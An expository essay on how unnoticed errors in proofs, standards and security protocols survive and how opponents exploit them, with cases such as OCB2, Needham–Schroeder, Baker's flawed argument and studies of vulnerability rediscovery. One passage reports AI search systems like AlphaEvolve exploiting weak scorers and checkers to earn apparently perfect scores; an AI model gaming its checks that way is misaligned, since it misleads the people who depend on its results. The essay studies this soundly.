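# Latent errors in trusted knowledge under adversarial pressure

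## What latent errors are and why opponents matter

Trusted knowledge contains errors that nobody has noticed, and some of them do harm only once somebody goes looking for them. The encryption method OCB2 is a well-documented case. Phillip Rogaway published a mathematical proof of its security in 2004, and OCB2 became part of an international standard in 2009. Cryptographers studied it at length and trusted it because of the proof, until Inoue and Minematsu (2018) showed in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* that an attacker could forge messages that the recipient would accept as genuine. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27 (2019), the committee in charge of the standard, then told users to stop using OCB2, and it was not in the next edition, ISO/IEC (2020).

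### The basic terms

The claim that OCB2 was secure is an example of *reference knowledge*, meaning statements that people or machines use without checking them again. Theorems, standards, textbook formulas and encyclopedia entries are mostly used this way. Nobody who builds a payment system re-derives the mathematics of its encryption, and trying to would usually waste effort. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines trust as "accepted dependence", and adds that the acceptance may be unthinking, or even unwilling where no alternative exists. It also suggests gauging one system's trust in another by the extent to which it has no means of coping when the other fails.

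A *latent error* is an error in accepted knowledge that nobody has noticed. An *exploitable error* is one that someone who knows of it can use to gain at the expense of people who rely on the false statement. Many latent errors are not exploitable. An error can also stay exploitable long after it has been noticed, since announcing a flaw does not by itself change the software or handbook that contains it.

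The *lifetime* of an error is the time from its publication to its public identification, about fourteen years for OCB2. If a criminal finds the error and keeps quiet, the lifetime continues, and this is probably the most dangerous part of it. The *detection rate* is the chance, per year or per hour of checking, that somebody finds a given error. At a constant 5 percent a year, an error would last twenty years on average.

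The term "latent error" comes from the study of accidents. The psychologist James Reason used it in *Latent errors and systems disasters*, a chapter of his book *Human Error* (1990). *Latent Error (or Latent Condition)*, a glossary entry from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, credits him with coining it, though Reason pointed readers to a 1984 work by Rasmussen and Pedersen. For Reason, an active error takes effect almost immediately and usually comes from someone at the controls, such as a pilot or a control room operator. A latent error comes from designers, managers or maintenance staff, and can lie dormant for a long time until it combines with other factors and breaches the system's defences. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (1990), Reason compared such failures to pathogens already in the body. He cited an analysis of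 387 root causes of events at nuclear power plants, which found that operators had initiated only about 8 percent of them.

Reason's latent errors are decisions and working conditions, whereas a latent error in a theorem or an encyclopedia is a wrong statement or argument that nobody has recognized as wrong. Reason (2000) calls his kind "latent conditions" in *Human error* and notes that the decisions behind them may have been sound. The conditions may also be in plain sight. In the AHRQ glossary's example, a hospital uses several types of infusion pump, which makes it easier to program one wrongly, and every nurse there can see the pumps.

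Computer science has a closer usage. For Avižienis and colleagues, latent errors are simply errors that are "present but not detected". (They reserve "error" for a bad state inside a running system and call the underlying defect a "fault", which stays dormant until some input activates it. A mistake in a standard is more like one of their dormant faults.)

### How a statement earns and loses trust

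A mathematical *proof* is an argument that goes from stated assumptions to a conclusion in steps, each of which follows from what came before. If every step is right, the conclusion holds in every case the assumptions cover, including cases nobody has tried, which no number of successful tests can guarantee. But proofs written for human readers leave out steps that the author expects an expert to fill in, and the missing steps can contain errors.

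*Peer review* is the assessment of a manuscript by outside experts, usually a few, before a journal publishes it. It checks less than outsiders tend to assume. Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, collects testimony on this from within mathematics. Fukui is a forensic psychiatrist and the essay is unrefereed, but on this point it relies on people who know the system. Nathanson, writing in the *Notices of the AMS*, thought that most papers in refereed journals are not really refereed. Greiffenhagen interviewed editors of leading journals and found that quick opinions about a paper's importance come first. The check for correctness comes later, takes a long time and does not guarantee that the paper is correct.

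A *retraction* is a journal's formal notice that readers should no longer rely on a published paper. The paper's claim may still be true. When Daniel Biss and Benson Farb retracted a theorem in 2009, four years after publishing it in a leading journal, their notice said that it "should be considered an open problem". The case appears in *Proof errors*, the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein's running list of mistakes in published proofs.

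*Formalization* means rewriting definitions, statements and proofs in a language that a computer can check step by step. People do this in a *proof assistant*, a program such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle. Much of the program helps users write proofs, but only one part, the *kernel*, accepts or rejects them. The kernel is small enough for people to examine closely.

People can therefore rely on proofs that nobody has read. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, working with the AI model Claude, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Fukui recounts that within a day several independently written checkers had accepted it, and two Lean organisations had certified both the statement and the proof.

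A checker may still contain a *soundness bug*, which lets it accept a proof of a false statement. The formal statement may also lack *faithfulness*, meaning agreement with the informal claim it should express. In that case, the computer has correctly checked a proof of a different statement.

### Four kinds of error

Whether an opponent can use an error depends on what exactly is wrong.

Sometimes the statement is false, which means there is at least one counterexample, a case in which it does not hold. In 1961 Jan-Erik Roos published a theorem in abstract algebra. According to an entry in Bernstein's list, many people came to know and use it, but Amnon Neeman outlined a counterexample in 2002. An opponent can use a false statement if somebody has staked something on it and the opponent can bring about the case where it fails. Roos's theorem protected no money or secrets, so it is hard to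 see who could have profited. The security theorem for OCB2 was also false, and people could have been relying on it to protect their messages.

A true statement can also rest on a broken proof. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993. Nick Katz's questions during refereeing exposed a gap, which Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired a year later. The theorem was true throughout, so an opponent who knew about the gap would have had no failing case to exploit.

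A broken proof does not show whether the theorem is true or false. When Semyon Alesker retracted a 1999 theorem in 2007, he wrote, "We do not know if Theorem A is true." For someone looking for counterexamples, such a gap is at least a hint about where to look.

People also apply true statements outside their conditions. A theorem of the form "if A, then B" gives no assurance once A fails, and an opponent can often make A fail. The best-known dispute of this kind concerns a protocol, a fixed exchange of messages by which two parties on a network establish each other's identity, that Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published in 1978. In 1995 Gavin Lowe described an attack on it by a dishonest participant. Paulson (2022), in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I*, objects that Needham and Schroeder had assumed an intruder who controls the network but is not a participant, and that the stronger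 opponent became a standard assumption only five years after their paper. He remembers Needham being "jolly annoyed". Yet *Programming Satan's Computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995), which the same Needham co-wrote, lists the attack among the serious errors that took a long time to discover. Even the protocol's co-author, then, did not consistently distinguish an error in the protocol from its use outside its assumptions, and a user with a dishonest colleague on the network is exposed to the attack in either case.

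Conditions are most dangerous when nobody has written them down. OCB3, a later relative of OCB2, had a security proof with an implicit condition. *A weakness in OCB3 used with short nonces* (2023) reports that the method can break this condition when the nonce (a number that should be fresh for every message) is short. Users then lose secrecy and protection against forgery until they change the key, even if their software implements the method correctly. OCB2 is partly an example of the same problem. *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue, Iwata and colleagues, 2019) traces its failure to a component that is secure only under technical restrictions that OCB2 did not always respect, which shows that misapplying one result can produce another that is false.

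The remaining kind is a mistake that later work copies. In 1970 a paper by Baker implicitly answered yes to a question about a class of functions in complex analysis, and later papers reused his argument to generalize the result. Julien Duval eventually noticed a flaw in the argument. In 2018 Lasse Rempe-Gillen and Dave Sixsmith showed that the answer is no, and they had to add a summary of the other papers affected.

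An opponent can exploit a copy whenever the original was exploitable and somebody relies on the copy. Copying mainly makes the opportunity last longer, because correcting the original does not correct the copies. It also makes comparing sources a weaker check. Engineers often guard against faults by running separate channels and comparing the results, but Avižienis and colleagues point out that faults with a common cause tend to produce similar errors, which the comparison cannot detect. Similarly, if two encyclopedias took a figure from the same wrong table, comparing them will not reveal the error.

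### Ordinary use and adversarial use

Ordinary users of a statement encounter its flaws only by chance, because they do not choose cases to make it fail. Suppose a formula gives a wrong answer for one input in a trillion, and people apply it to a million random inputs a year. They should expect to encounter the flaw about once in a million years. Someone who has worked out which input fails can produce the failure immediately.

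Knowledge is under *adversarial pressure* when it is used while a person or an optimizing program searches for cases in which that knowledge fails. If those cases are rare, their rarity gives some protection against an opponent who tries inputs at random, but very little against one who studies the statement and works out where it must fail.

Anderson and Needham give the example of one of Britain's largest banks, which stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the cash card without tying it to the account number. Honest customers would never have noticed the error, because each of their cards carried its owner's PIN and account number. Criminals exploited it, and the resulting fraud led to at least two trials. The bad publicity forced the bank to redesign the service.

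Anderson and Needham liken a network under an opponent's control to a computer that gives answers "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment", and they name this computer after Satan. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, contrasts it with "Murphy's computer", which suffers from random errors and mistakes that engineers have plenty of methods for handling. Those methods do not work against an opponent. The protocols that Anderson and Needham discuss consist of about two to five messages, short enough for an expert to read in minutes, yet one published in 1982 contained a disastrous flaw that nobody noticed for twelve years. The attack on the Needham–Schroeder protocol took seventeen years to find.

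James Reason pictured a system's defences as slices of Swiss cheese, with an accident occurring when the holes in many slices momentarily line up. In his examples, this was largely due to chance, such as an unusually cold night before the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* or an unusually high tide at Zeebrugge before a ferry disaster there. An opponent can line up the holes deliberately. So a long record of trouble-free ordinary use is decent evidence that a statement is safe in ordinary use, but poor evidence about how it will hold up under attack.

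A searcher can exploit a latent error without bad intentions, or any intentions at all. AlphaEvolve, an AI system from Google DeepMind, looks for solutions to mathematical problems by writing and improving programs. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) applies it to a problem in algebraic geometry. The user supplies a fixed scorer, and AlphaEvolve repeatedly edits a small program, scores the results and builds on the candidates with high scores. The search cannot separate programs that solve the problem from programs that exploit a flaw in the scorer if both score well. The mathematicians had to watch for apparently perfect scores that came from weak tests or a defect in the scoring.

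*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which covers a much wider range of problems, reports the same thing under the name "cheating phenomenon". Some of the cheating involved conditions that should hold everywhere, such as a function being positive. A program that checks only a finite set of points can pass a function that dips below zero between them, and AlphaEvolve exploited such gaps. In other cases, it exploited unreliable answers from a cheap language model that did part of the checking.

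A checker like that might have served human mathematicians for years, since a person who claims a function is positive normally has some reason to think so. Optimization exposes the checker's gaps quickly, but the people who wrote it see them and can repair it, whereas a thief who finds a gap in a standard has a strong incentive to keep it secret.

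## Why an attacker needs to find only one error

An engineer can learn something from a program's trouble-free use about how often it will fail in future, and in 1996 the reliability researchers Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield worked out how much. *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2002) repeats the derivation, which takes only a few lines.

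### How much a long record of use guarantees

Suppose a fault makes a program fail r times per hour on average, and somebody repairs it the first time it causes a failure. The chance that it survives t hours of use is exp(−rt), so its expected contribution to the later failure rate is r × exp(−rt). This is small if the fault rarely causes failures, and also if it causes them often, because somebody has almost certainly repaired it by then. The contribution is largest at r = 1/t, where it equals 1/(et), with e about 2.718. N faults therefore contribute at most N/(et).

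For a program with 100 faults and 10,000 hours of use, the bound is 100/(2.718 × 10,000), or about 0.0037 failures per hour, which is one failure in roughly 270 hours. Reaching one failure in a billion hours, starting from the same 100 faults, could take 37 billion hours of prior use, or about four million years on a single machine.

If users must encounter a fault several times before anyone repairs it, the bound rises in proportion. *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*, by the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson, cites a finding that IBM repaired bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time somebody reported them. At that rate, the 270 hours would shrink to 34. Anderson and two colleagues showed that, up to a constant factor, the bound also describes how large programs should typically behave, so it is not wildly pessimistic.

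The derivation assumes that repairing one fault leaves the others unaffected, that no two faults cause the same failure, and that each fault keeps the same rate r over time. The last assumption requires future users to supply the same mix of inputs as past users did. An attacker has no reason to do that. As Ozment (2005) points out in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, many attacks consist of deliberately feeding a program abnormal data that ordinary use would hardly ever produce.

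Suppose each of the 100 faults causes a failure only once in a million hours of use. Ordinary users then see about one failure in 10,000 hours, which is far better than the bound requires, and reasonably conclude that the program is in good shape. But after 10,000 hours, about 99 of the faults remain for an attacker to find.

The guarantee is probably even weaker for theorems and handbook formulas, because it also depends on people noticing failures. A program crash is hard to miss, but an engineer who applies a false theorem may just get a wrong number that looks plausible.

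### A lone attacker and a rich defender

A defender who deliberately searches for errors may achieve little, even by searching much harder than the attacker. *Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) shows this with an invented example. Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer that holds a list of informers. Brian's job is to stop him by finding the bugs first. The computer runs Windows 2000, which Anderson assumes has a million bugs, each taking an average of a billion hours of testing to find. Paddy has a day job and can spare 1,000 hours a year. Brian has 10 million hours a year, because he has the source code, dozens of PhDs and the help of allied governments.

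Anderson writes that in the first year Paddy finds one bug and Brian finds 100,000, but the chance that Brian has found Paddy's bug is only 10 percent. Paddy's figure is right, since a million bugs times 1,000 hours divided by a billion is one. Brian's figures are ten times too high. They fit 100 million hours a year, but Anderson gives him 10 million, which would find only about 10,000 bugs. The table shows both versions, assuming the two men search the same unchanged product independently.

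| | Brian has 10 million hours a year | Brian has 100 million hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs Brian finds in the first year | about 10,000 | about 95,000 |
| Chance that he has found Paddy's first bug after one year | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| The same chance after ten years | 9.5% | 63% |
| Chance that he has found all ten of Paddy's bugs after ten years | under one in ten billion | about 1% |

Because of the slip, Anderson understates his conclusion. Even if Brian has 100 million hours a year, 100,000 times as many as Paddy, he will probably miss the bug that Paddy found. Anderson also says that Brian will find it after ten years, but the chance of that is 63 percent. To be 99 percent sure of having found one particular bug, Brian would need about 4.6 billion hours.

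Anderson considers what might reduce the attacker's advantage. If only 1 percent of the bugs matter for security, Paddy needs about 100 people working at his pace to find one a year, but their combined 100,000 hours are still a tiny fraction of Brian's. A single repair may remove a whole class of bugs, for example if a new compiler can prevent half of all the bugs. This helps a great deal where it is possible. So does making the security-critical part of a system small enough for people to find all of its bugs, which is also why developers keep the kernel of a proof assistant small.

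In his later paper on open and closed systems, Anderson supposes that hiding a program's source code makes every bug several times harder to find. This slows the attacker and the defender by the same factor, so under the standard assumptions the program ends up equally secure whether or not its source is hidden. Anderson stresses that those assumptions often fail, partly because hostile testers tend to find more bugs than evaluators paid by the vendor.

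### How often searchers find the same bug

The weakest assumption in the story of Paddy and Brian is that every bug is equally hard to find. If some are much easier than others, both men will tend to find the easy ones, and Brian will know about Paddy's bug more often than in the table. Suppose that 1 percent of the bugs are 100 times easier to find than the rest. In a year, Brian finds nearly all of the easy ones in his 100 million hours. About half of the bugs Paddy finds are easy ones, so the chance that Brian already knows about a bug Paddy finds rises from about 10 percent to 55 percent.

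Ozment expects such collisions because people use similar tools, concentrate on the same small security-critical parts of a product, and all look for a new type of flaw once somebody has described it. His evidence comes from Microsoft's security bulletins for 2002 to 2004, which credited outside reporters for 182 vulnerabilities (bugs that matter for security). For 14 of these, or 7.7 percent, at least two people had independently reported the same vulnerability while Microsoft was working on the repair.

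Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, assembled more than 2,600 vulnerabilities, mostly serious ones, and found that 12.7 percent had more than one independent discoverer. The rate was 10.8 percent for the browser Chrome, 14 percent for Firefox and 21.9 percent for the phone system Android. For OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, it was only 3.4 percent, but that rests on two duplicates. (These are corrected figures. The first version of the paper had somewhat higher rates for both browsers, partly because some of Chrome's apparent duplicates came from Google's own testing software reporting a bug twice.)

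Both counts probably miss many collisions. They stop when the fix becomes public, after which nobody has much reason to report the same bug again, and they can't include discoveries that criminals keep secret.

A 2017 study from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, comes closer to Paddy's situation because it followed a private collection of vulnerabilities that their holders were keeping secret. Outsiders had discovered 0.87 percent of the collection after 90 days, 5.7 percent after a year and 40 percent after fourteen years, according to CyberScoop. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* gives an average life expectancy of 6.9 years and warns that the collection was small and may not be typical. If outsiders had discovered 5.7 percent of the remaining vulnerabilities each year, they would have found 56 percent after fourteen years. The actual figure of 40 percent fits the idea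 that outsiders find the easy bugs early and the remaining ones last longer, though a small collection can't settle it.

The objection is correct, and collisions are too common to ignore, but they aren't enough to protect Brian because Paddy can respond to a collision by finding another bug. If Brian already knows about a fraction c of the bugs Paddy finds, Paddy needs to find 1/(1 − c) bugs on average to get one that Brian doesn't know about. That is about 1.3 bugs at Android's collision rate of 21.9 percent, and still only about 2.2 at 55 percent.

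The collision rate matters more for deciding whether defensive searching is worthwhile at all. Eric Rescorla argued in 2004 that attackers were unlikely to rediscover the bugs that well-meaning researchers found, and that announcing a fix mainly alerts attackers to a bug they would otherwise have missed, while many users are slow to install the fix. Ozment presented his 7.7 percent figure in reply. The rate also matters to governments that keep vulnerabilities for espionage, since a higher rate makes it more likely that somebody else will use the same bug against their own citizens.

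These rates mostly predate AI systems that search for bugs, and searchers who share a tool probably find the same bugs more often. In June 2026, *AI lovci na bagove zatrpali Linux bezbednosnu listu* (2026) described how researchers running the same AI systems had swamped the Linux kernel's security list with separate reports of the same findings. (This kernel is the operating system's core, unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant.) In November, OpenAI announced that its cybersecurity model had found nearly 1,000 security issues in the Linux kernel. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* that people were already publicly discussing a third of them. Antipov (2026) reports in *Нашли дыру в Linux с помощью ИИ — забудьте о секретности* that the kernel's developers now publicly repair flaws found with AI, although they leave details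 of how to exploit a flaw out of the record of the change.

A high collision rate should favour defenders, who can run the same search before the attacker does, but someone still has to fix the errors they find. Anderson joked that Brian would send Microsoft a "firehose" of bug reports and the company would start filtering them out. Linux now has a similar problem. Each release used to fix about 500 catalogued vulnerabilities, but Linux 7.2 fixed more than 1,500, according to *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* (2026). In Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*, maintainers describe themselves as "completely overwhelmed".

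### When the calculation of safety may be wrong

Brian might try to escape the race by proving that an attack is impossible, or at least extremely improbable, but then his safety depends on the proof. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) examines how far to trust a very small calculated risk when the calculation may contain a mistake. The paper is about catastrophes such as asteroid impacts and particle collider accidents, but its reasoning is general.

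Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. A report that puts the risk at one in a billion has really estimated P(X | A), the probability of X if the argument is sound. The overall probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose an argument puts a risk at 10⁻⁹ but has a 1 percent chance of being flawed, and the risk is 10⁻³ if it is. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes just under 10⁻⁹ to the total risk, and the possibility that it is flawed contributes 10⁻⁵. The total is about one in 100,000, ten thousand times the claimed risk, and lowering the claimed risk would barely change it. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to a physicist's statement that the probability of a collider producing a disastrous black hole was below 10⁻⁴⁰. With the other two numbers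 unchanged, the total would still be about one in 100,000.

A 1 percent chance of a flaw is on the high side of what Ord and colleagues use, though within the range they discuss. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and note that many serious flaws never lead to a retraction. A flaw may be in the theory, the model that applies the theory to the case, or the arithmetic. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7.

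The safety report for the collider at Brookhaven in the United States relied on an analysis that put the risk from one type of accident below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. The analysis had around 30 steps, so a one in 10,000 chance of error per step would give about a 0.3 percent chance of an error somewhere. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in the analysis. It treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, although if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would have been around to observe it. Their corrected estimate was even lower, below 10⁻¹² per year, so the flaw had not concealed a large risk.

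Ord and colleagues answer several objections:

- A mistake could just as well mean that the true risk is lower. They reply that when the claimed risk is 10⁻⁹, almost any other value is higher.
- Some doubt will always remain. They agree, but a second, independent argument reduces it. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva has three layers, each of which still gives some protection if the one before it fails.
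- The reasoning would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. They reply that there is no more reason to expect disaster from dropping it than from holding on to it, so the two risks cancel out.
- Their own argument may be wrong. Even if there is a 90 percent chance that it is, they calculate, a claimed 10⁻⁹ that they would have raised to 10⁻⁶ should still rise to about 10⁻⁷.

These replies mostly work. The harder problem is that the result depends almost entirely on P(X | not A), which nobody knows how to measure. In the worked example, lowering it from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁷ brings the total down to 2 × 10⁻⁹, barely above the original claim. A flaw in an argument for safety is not evidence of danger, and one could well believe that the risk from colliders would be tiny even if the argument failed. Ord and colleagues admit that this term is the hardest to estimate, and conclude that anyone who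 assumes a very low value should justify it.

An opponent makes a low value for P(X | not A) much harder to defend. A code-breaker searches for the mistake in a security proof, while particles collide the same way whether or not a physicist's reasoning is mistaken. With an opponent, P(X | not A) is roughly the chance that he finds the flaw and can use it. If a proof puts the chance of a forged message at 10⁻²⁰, but the proof has a 1 percent chance of being flawed and an opponent would have a 10 percent chance of exploiting a flaw, the risk is about one in a thousand.

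### Gwern on mistakes in mathematics

The pseudonymous writer Gwern applies this reasoning to mathematics in *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*. If even published proofs are sometimes wrong, then no proof can justify more confidence than the error rate of proofs allows. But Gwern, who is not a mathematician, thinks wrong proofs of true theorems are far more common than wrong proofs of false ones: "although the proofs are usually wrong, the results are usually right." In one of the essay's examples, Olga Taussky-Todd spent three years correcting David Hilbert's collected papers for publication, and repaired all but one of them without major changes to the theorems.

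In terms of the formula, Gwern thinks that P(not A) is fairly large for a mathematical proof, but that the theorem is usually true anyway. Perhaps mathematicians have a feel for the truth that they express poorly in their written arguments. As Gwern says, the evidence is anecdotal. The anecdotes come from results that somebody went back and checked, so they can't include false theorems that nobody has re-examined.

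In a comment quoted in Gwern's essay, Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote *Probing the Improbable*, suspects that mathematicians' feel for the truth is limited to their own field, and he sees no comparable "nose for truth" in risk assessment. A mathematician friend of his objected, guessing that far fewer than 1 percent of mathematics papers were seriously flawed. The philosopher Haim Gaifman, whom Gwern also quotes, accepts that errors are numerous but thinks there is nothing philosophically interesting to say about them.

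Even if Gwern is right, "usually right" describes a typical theorem, and an attacker can choose which theorem to target. Suppose that half of all proofs are broken and that 1 percent of the theorems with broken proofs are false. A random theorem is then 99.5 percent likely to be true. If a system depends on 100 such theorems and their errors are independent, there is about a 39 percent chance that at least one is false. This estimate is probably too pessimistic for heavily used theorems, because they have had more readers than most.

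## How long flawed proofs survive in mathematics

Roos's theorem stood for 41 years before Neeman refuted it in *A counterexample to a 1961 theorem in homological algebra*. The table gives eleven cases with reasonably firm dates, most of them from Bernstein's list or from *Some instructive mathematical errors* (Brent, 2021), a survey that includes some of Brent's own mistakes.

| Result | Published | Flaw found | How the flaw came to light | What became of the result |
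|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kempe: four colours are enough for any map | 1879 | 1890 | Percy Heawood found a map that defeats Kempe's method | True; first correct proof in 1976 |
| Tait: the same theorem | 1880 | 1891 | Julius Petersen pointed out an unproved assumption | True, as above |
| Roos: limits in abstract algebra | 1961 | 2002 | Counterexample | False as stated, true with an extra condition |
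| Baker: invariant regions of complex functions | 1970 | 2016 | Julien Duval noticed a missing case | Open; the broader claim behind it is false |
| Brent: speed of a method for finding common divisors | 1976 | 1997 | Donald Knuth was revising a textbook | Corrected |
| Kapranov and Voevodsky: an algebraic description of shapes | 1991 | 1998 | Counterexample, which Voevodsky accepted only in 2013 | False |
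| Voevodsky: a lemma about motivic cohomology | in circulation from 1993 | 1999 or 2000 | The author was lecturing on it | False; a weaker lemma was enough |
| Nakamura and Uhlmann: an inverse problem in elasticity | 1994 | 2003 | The authors retracted it | Unproved at the retraction |
| Alesker: Theorem A | 1999 | 2007 | The author retracted it | Unproved at the retraction |
| Brandão and Plenio: a theorem in quantum information | 2010 | 2022 | Seven people, including both authors, described the error | Unproved in 2022; new proofs in 2024 |
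| Vassilev-Missana: a formula involving primes | 2016 | 2021 | Brent was reading a paper that relied on it | False |

A flawed proof can still contain useful ideas or be repaired. Appel and Haken used some of Kempe's ideas in their 1976 proof of the four color theorem. According to *Homotopy limits of complexes* (2026), Roos's theorem holds if the algebraic setting also has what specialists call a generator. Formalization has exposed more errors, including some in a 1976 lemma by Norbert Roby and in more than 30 claims about finite simple groups.

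### Baker's missing case

Baker's 1970 paper is three pages long and contains one result. It is about transcendental entire functions, such as e^z, which are given on the whole complex plane by a power series with infinitely many nonzero terms. Such a function f maps the plane into itself, so it can be applied repeatedly. A region is completely invariant if it consists of exactly those points that f sends into it. Baker wanted to show that f cannot have two separate completely invariant regions.

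His argument ignored the repeated application and aimed at something broader. Take any two regions G₁ and G₂ that do not overlap and have no holes. The preimage of G₁ is the set of all points that f sends into G₁. Baker argued that at least one of the two preimages must fall into separate pieces. A completely invariant region is its own preimage and is in one piece, so two of them would contradict this. Rempe-Gillen and Sixsmith (2018), in *On connected preimages of simply-connected domains under entire functions*, set out his reasoning, which goes roughly as follows:

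1. Suppose that both preimages are in one piece. Draw a line segment from a point in G₁ to a point in G₂, chosen so that f maps two different arcs onto it.
2. Join the two arcs at one end by a curve inside the preimage of G₁, and at the other end by a curve inside the preimage of G₂. After some trimming, the arcs and curves enclose a four-sided region D.
3. The function sends the boundary of D to the segment and two further curves, one inside G₁ and one inside G₂. Since G₁ and G₂ have no holes, neither curve can encircle the far end of the segment.
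4. The image of D must therefore extend to infinity. But D is bounded, so its image is bounded too, which is a contradiction.

Step 4 is wrong. It would be right if G₁ and G₂ stayed near their own ends of the segment, but a region without holes can be shaped like a letter C. If G₂ curls around the starting point in G₁ and crosses the segment a second time, part of the segment and part of the curve in G₂ can enclose a bounded pocket that contains the image of D. Duval noticed this 46 years after publication.

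Rempe-Gillen and Sixsmith showed that the missing case cannot be handled separately. For the function e^z + z, they constructed infinitely many non-overlapping regions without holes, each with a connected preimage. The construction extends a thin "snake" from one region around another, then swaps their roles, and repeats this forever. Baker's broader claim is therefore false. His theorem about completely invariant regions may still be true, but a proof would have to use how the function behaves when applied repeatedly.

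By then six papers, including Baker's, contained the same flaw. Rempe-Gillen and Sixsmith traced the results that relied on them. Five of those results still hold, three of them because they concern only functions for which the argument can be repaired. Several others are open, including one that three papers had each derived from Baker's theorem. One published theorem, from 2008, is false, though no other paper used it. The list may be incomplete because some of the six papers are heavily cited for other, undisputed results, which makes it hard to tell which papers relied on the flawed arguments.

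### A false formula that took a calculation to refute

Baker's error takes some imagination to see. Vassilev-Missana's does not. Let P(s) be the sum of 1/pˢ over all primes p, and let ζ(s), the Riemann zeta function, be the sum of 1/nˢ over all positive whole numbers n. In 2016 a refereed journal published a theorem equivalent to

2/ζ(s) = 2 − 2P(s) + P(s)² − P(2s)

for every whole number s above 1. The left side has a well-known expansion. Apart from the factor of 2, it starts with 1, subtracts 1/nˢ for every prime n, adds it for every product of two different primes, subtracts it for every product of three, and so on. The right side matches this up to products of two primes and then stops. The first number it misses is 30, which is 2 × 3 × 5.

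Brent used the missing 30 as one of his disproofs. For another, he set s = 2, which gives 1.2159 on the left and 1.2230 on the right. He recommends checking identities numerically whenever convenient, and says this catches a surprising number of errors.

The false formula lasted five years. Brent came to it through a preprint that Léo Agélas sent him in March 2021, which claimed to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis. An extension of the 2016 formula was central to the argument, and Agélas had also borrowed the original formula's reasoning. His conclusion was still true. Fukui records that the Lean proof released in November 2026 also covers the generalized hypothesis.

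### Why errors last

Referees can miss a formula that fails at s = 2 because they typically do not read a proof line by line. They check the places where they expect difficulty and anything that looks suspicious. There is often only one referee, who usually knows who wrote the paper and takes the author's reputation into account. These findings come from *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2024), which draws on 95 interviews, nearly all with journal editors, and more than 100 referee reports and related letters. In an earlier survey of 13 editors, only half expected referees to check every detail.

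Reputation can delay a correction even when somebody has noticed the problem. In 1888 Edvard Phragmén, who was preparing Henri Poincaré's prize-winning paper on the motion of three bodies for print, wrote that he would not hesitate to call one passage a great mistake "if the author were not what he is". A year later Poincaré admitted that his claimed proof of the stability of the solar system was invalid. The journal had already printed the paper, and its editor had to recall the copies. According to Brent, printing the corrected version cost Poincaré more than the prize was worth. (In correcting the error he discovered the phenomenon of chaos, so he probably did well out of it.)

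The Fields medallist Vladimir Voevodsky gave the best-known account of how errors survive in work that mathematicians trust. In the 1990s he worked on motivic cohomology, a way of attaching algebraic information to geometric objects. A central paper in that field, by Spencer Bloch, had a mistake in its first lemma, and the repair replaced one paragraph with 30 pages. Voevodsky and two colleagues found a way around Bloch's lemma that relied on one of Voevodsky's own papers. Voevodsky (2014) writes in *Univalent Foundations* that several groups studied that paper in seminars from 1993 onwards and used it in their work, but none of them noticed that a key lemma was false. He found the error himself in 1999 or 2000, while giving lectures at which Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. A weaker lemma was enough for all the applications, and the corrected argument appeared in 2006.

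Voevodsky wrote that the episode scared him, and he did not think it was an accident. He wrote that when a trusted author makes a technical argument that is hard to check and resembles arguments known to be correct, it is "hardly ever checked in detail". In his case, the seminar groups were competent and motivated, but they were reading the paper to use it, whereas Deligne was reading to check it.

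Sometimes specialists know about a flaw but outsiders don't. *Errors in mathematics literature*, a blog post by gaddeswarup (2013), quotes a passage from an article by Joseph Grcar about "gray areas" in which experts know that proofs are incomplete or partly wrong. The experts also know which statements are safe to use, so the flaws do them little harm. Newcomers and computer programs have only the printed version to go on, and an AI system that learns from published papers is in much the same position.

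Getting a correction into print can be difficult. Theodore Hill found counterexamples to claims in a 2006 paper by Steven Brams, Michael Jones and Christian Klamler on fair division, the problem of dividing something among people who value its parts differently. He eventually published his account himself, under the sarcastic title *How to Publish Counterexamples in 1 2 3 Easy Steps* (2009). Bernstein sees this history as an illustration of how broken the process of correcting published papers is. Cain (2007), in *Reliable Research Literature*, a letter to the *Notices of the AMS*, accused some good journals of doing nothing about reports of serious errors, or of obstructing corrections. Stoimenow (2022) also criticizes how journals respond to such reports, and blames both automation and a long-standing complacency among academics. These are complaints by aggrieved or at least unhappy people,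 and nobody has a reason to write an essay about a journal that corrects an error promptly, so they show that obstruction happens but not how often.

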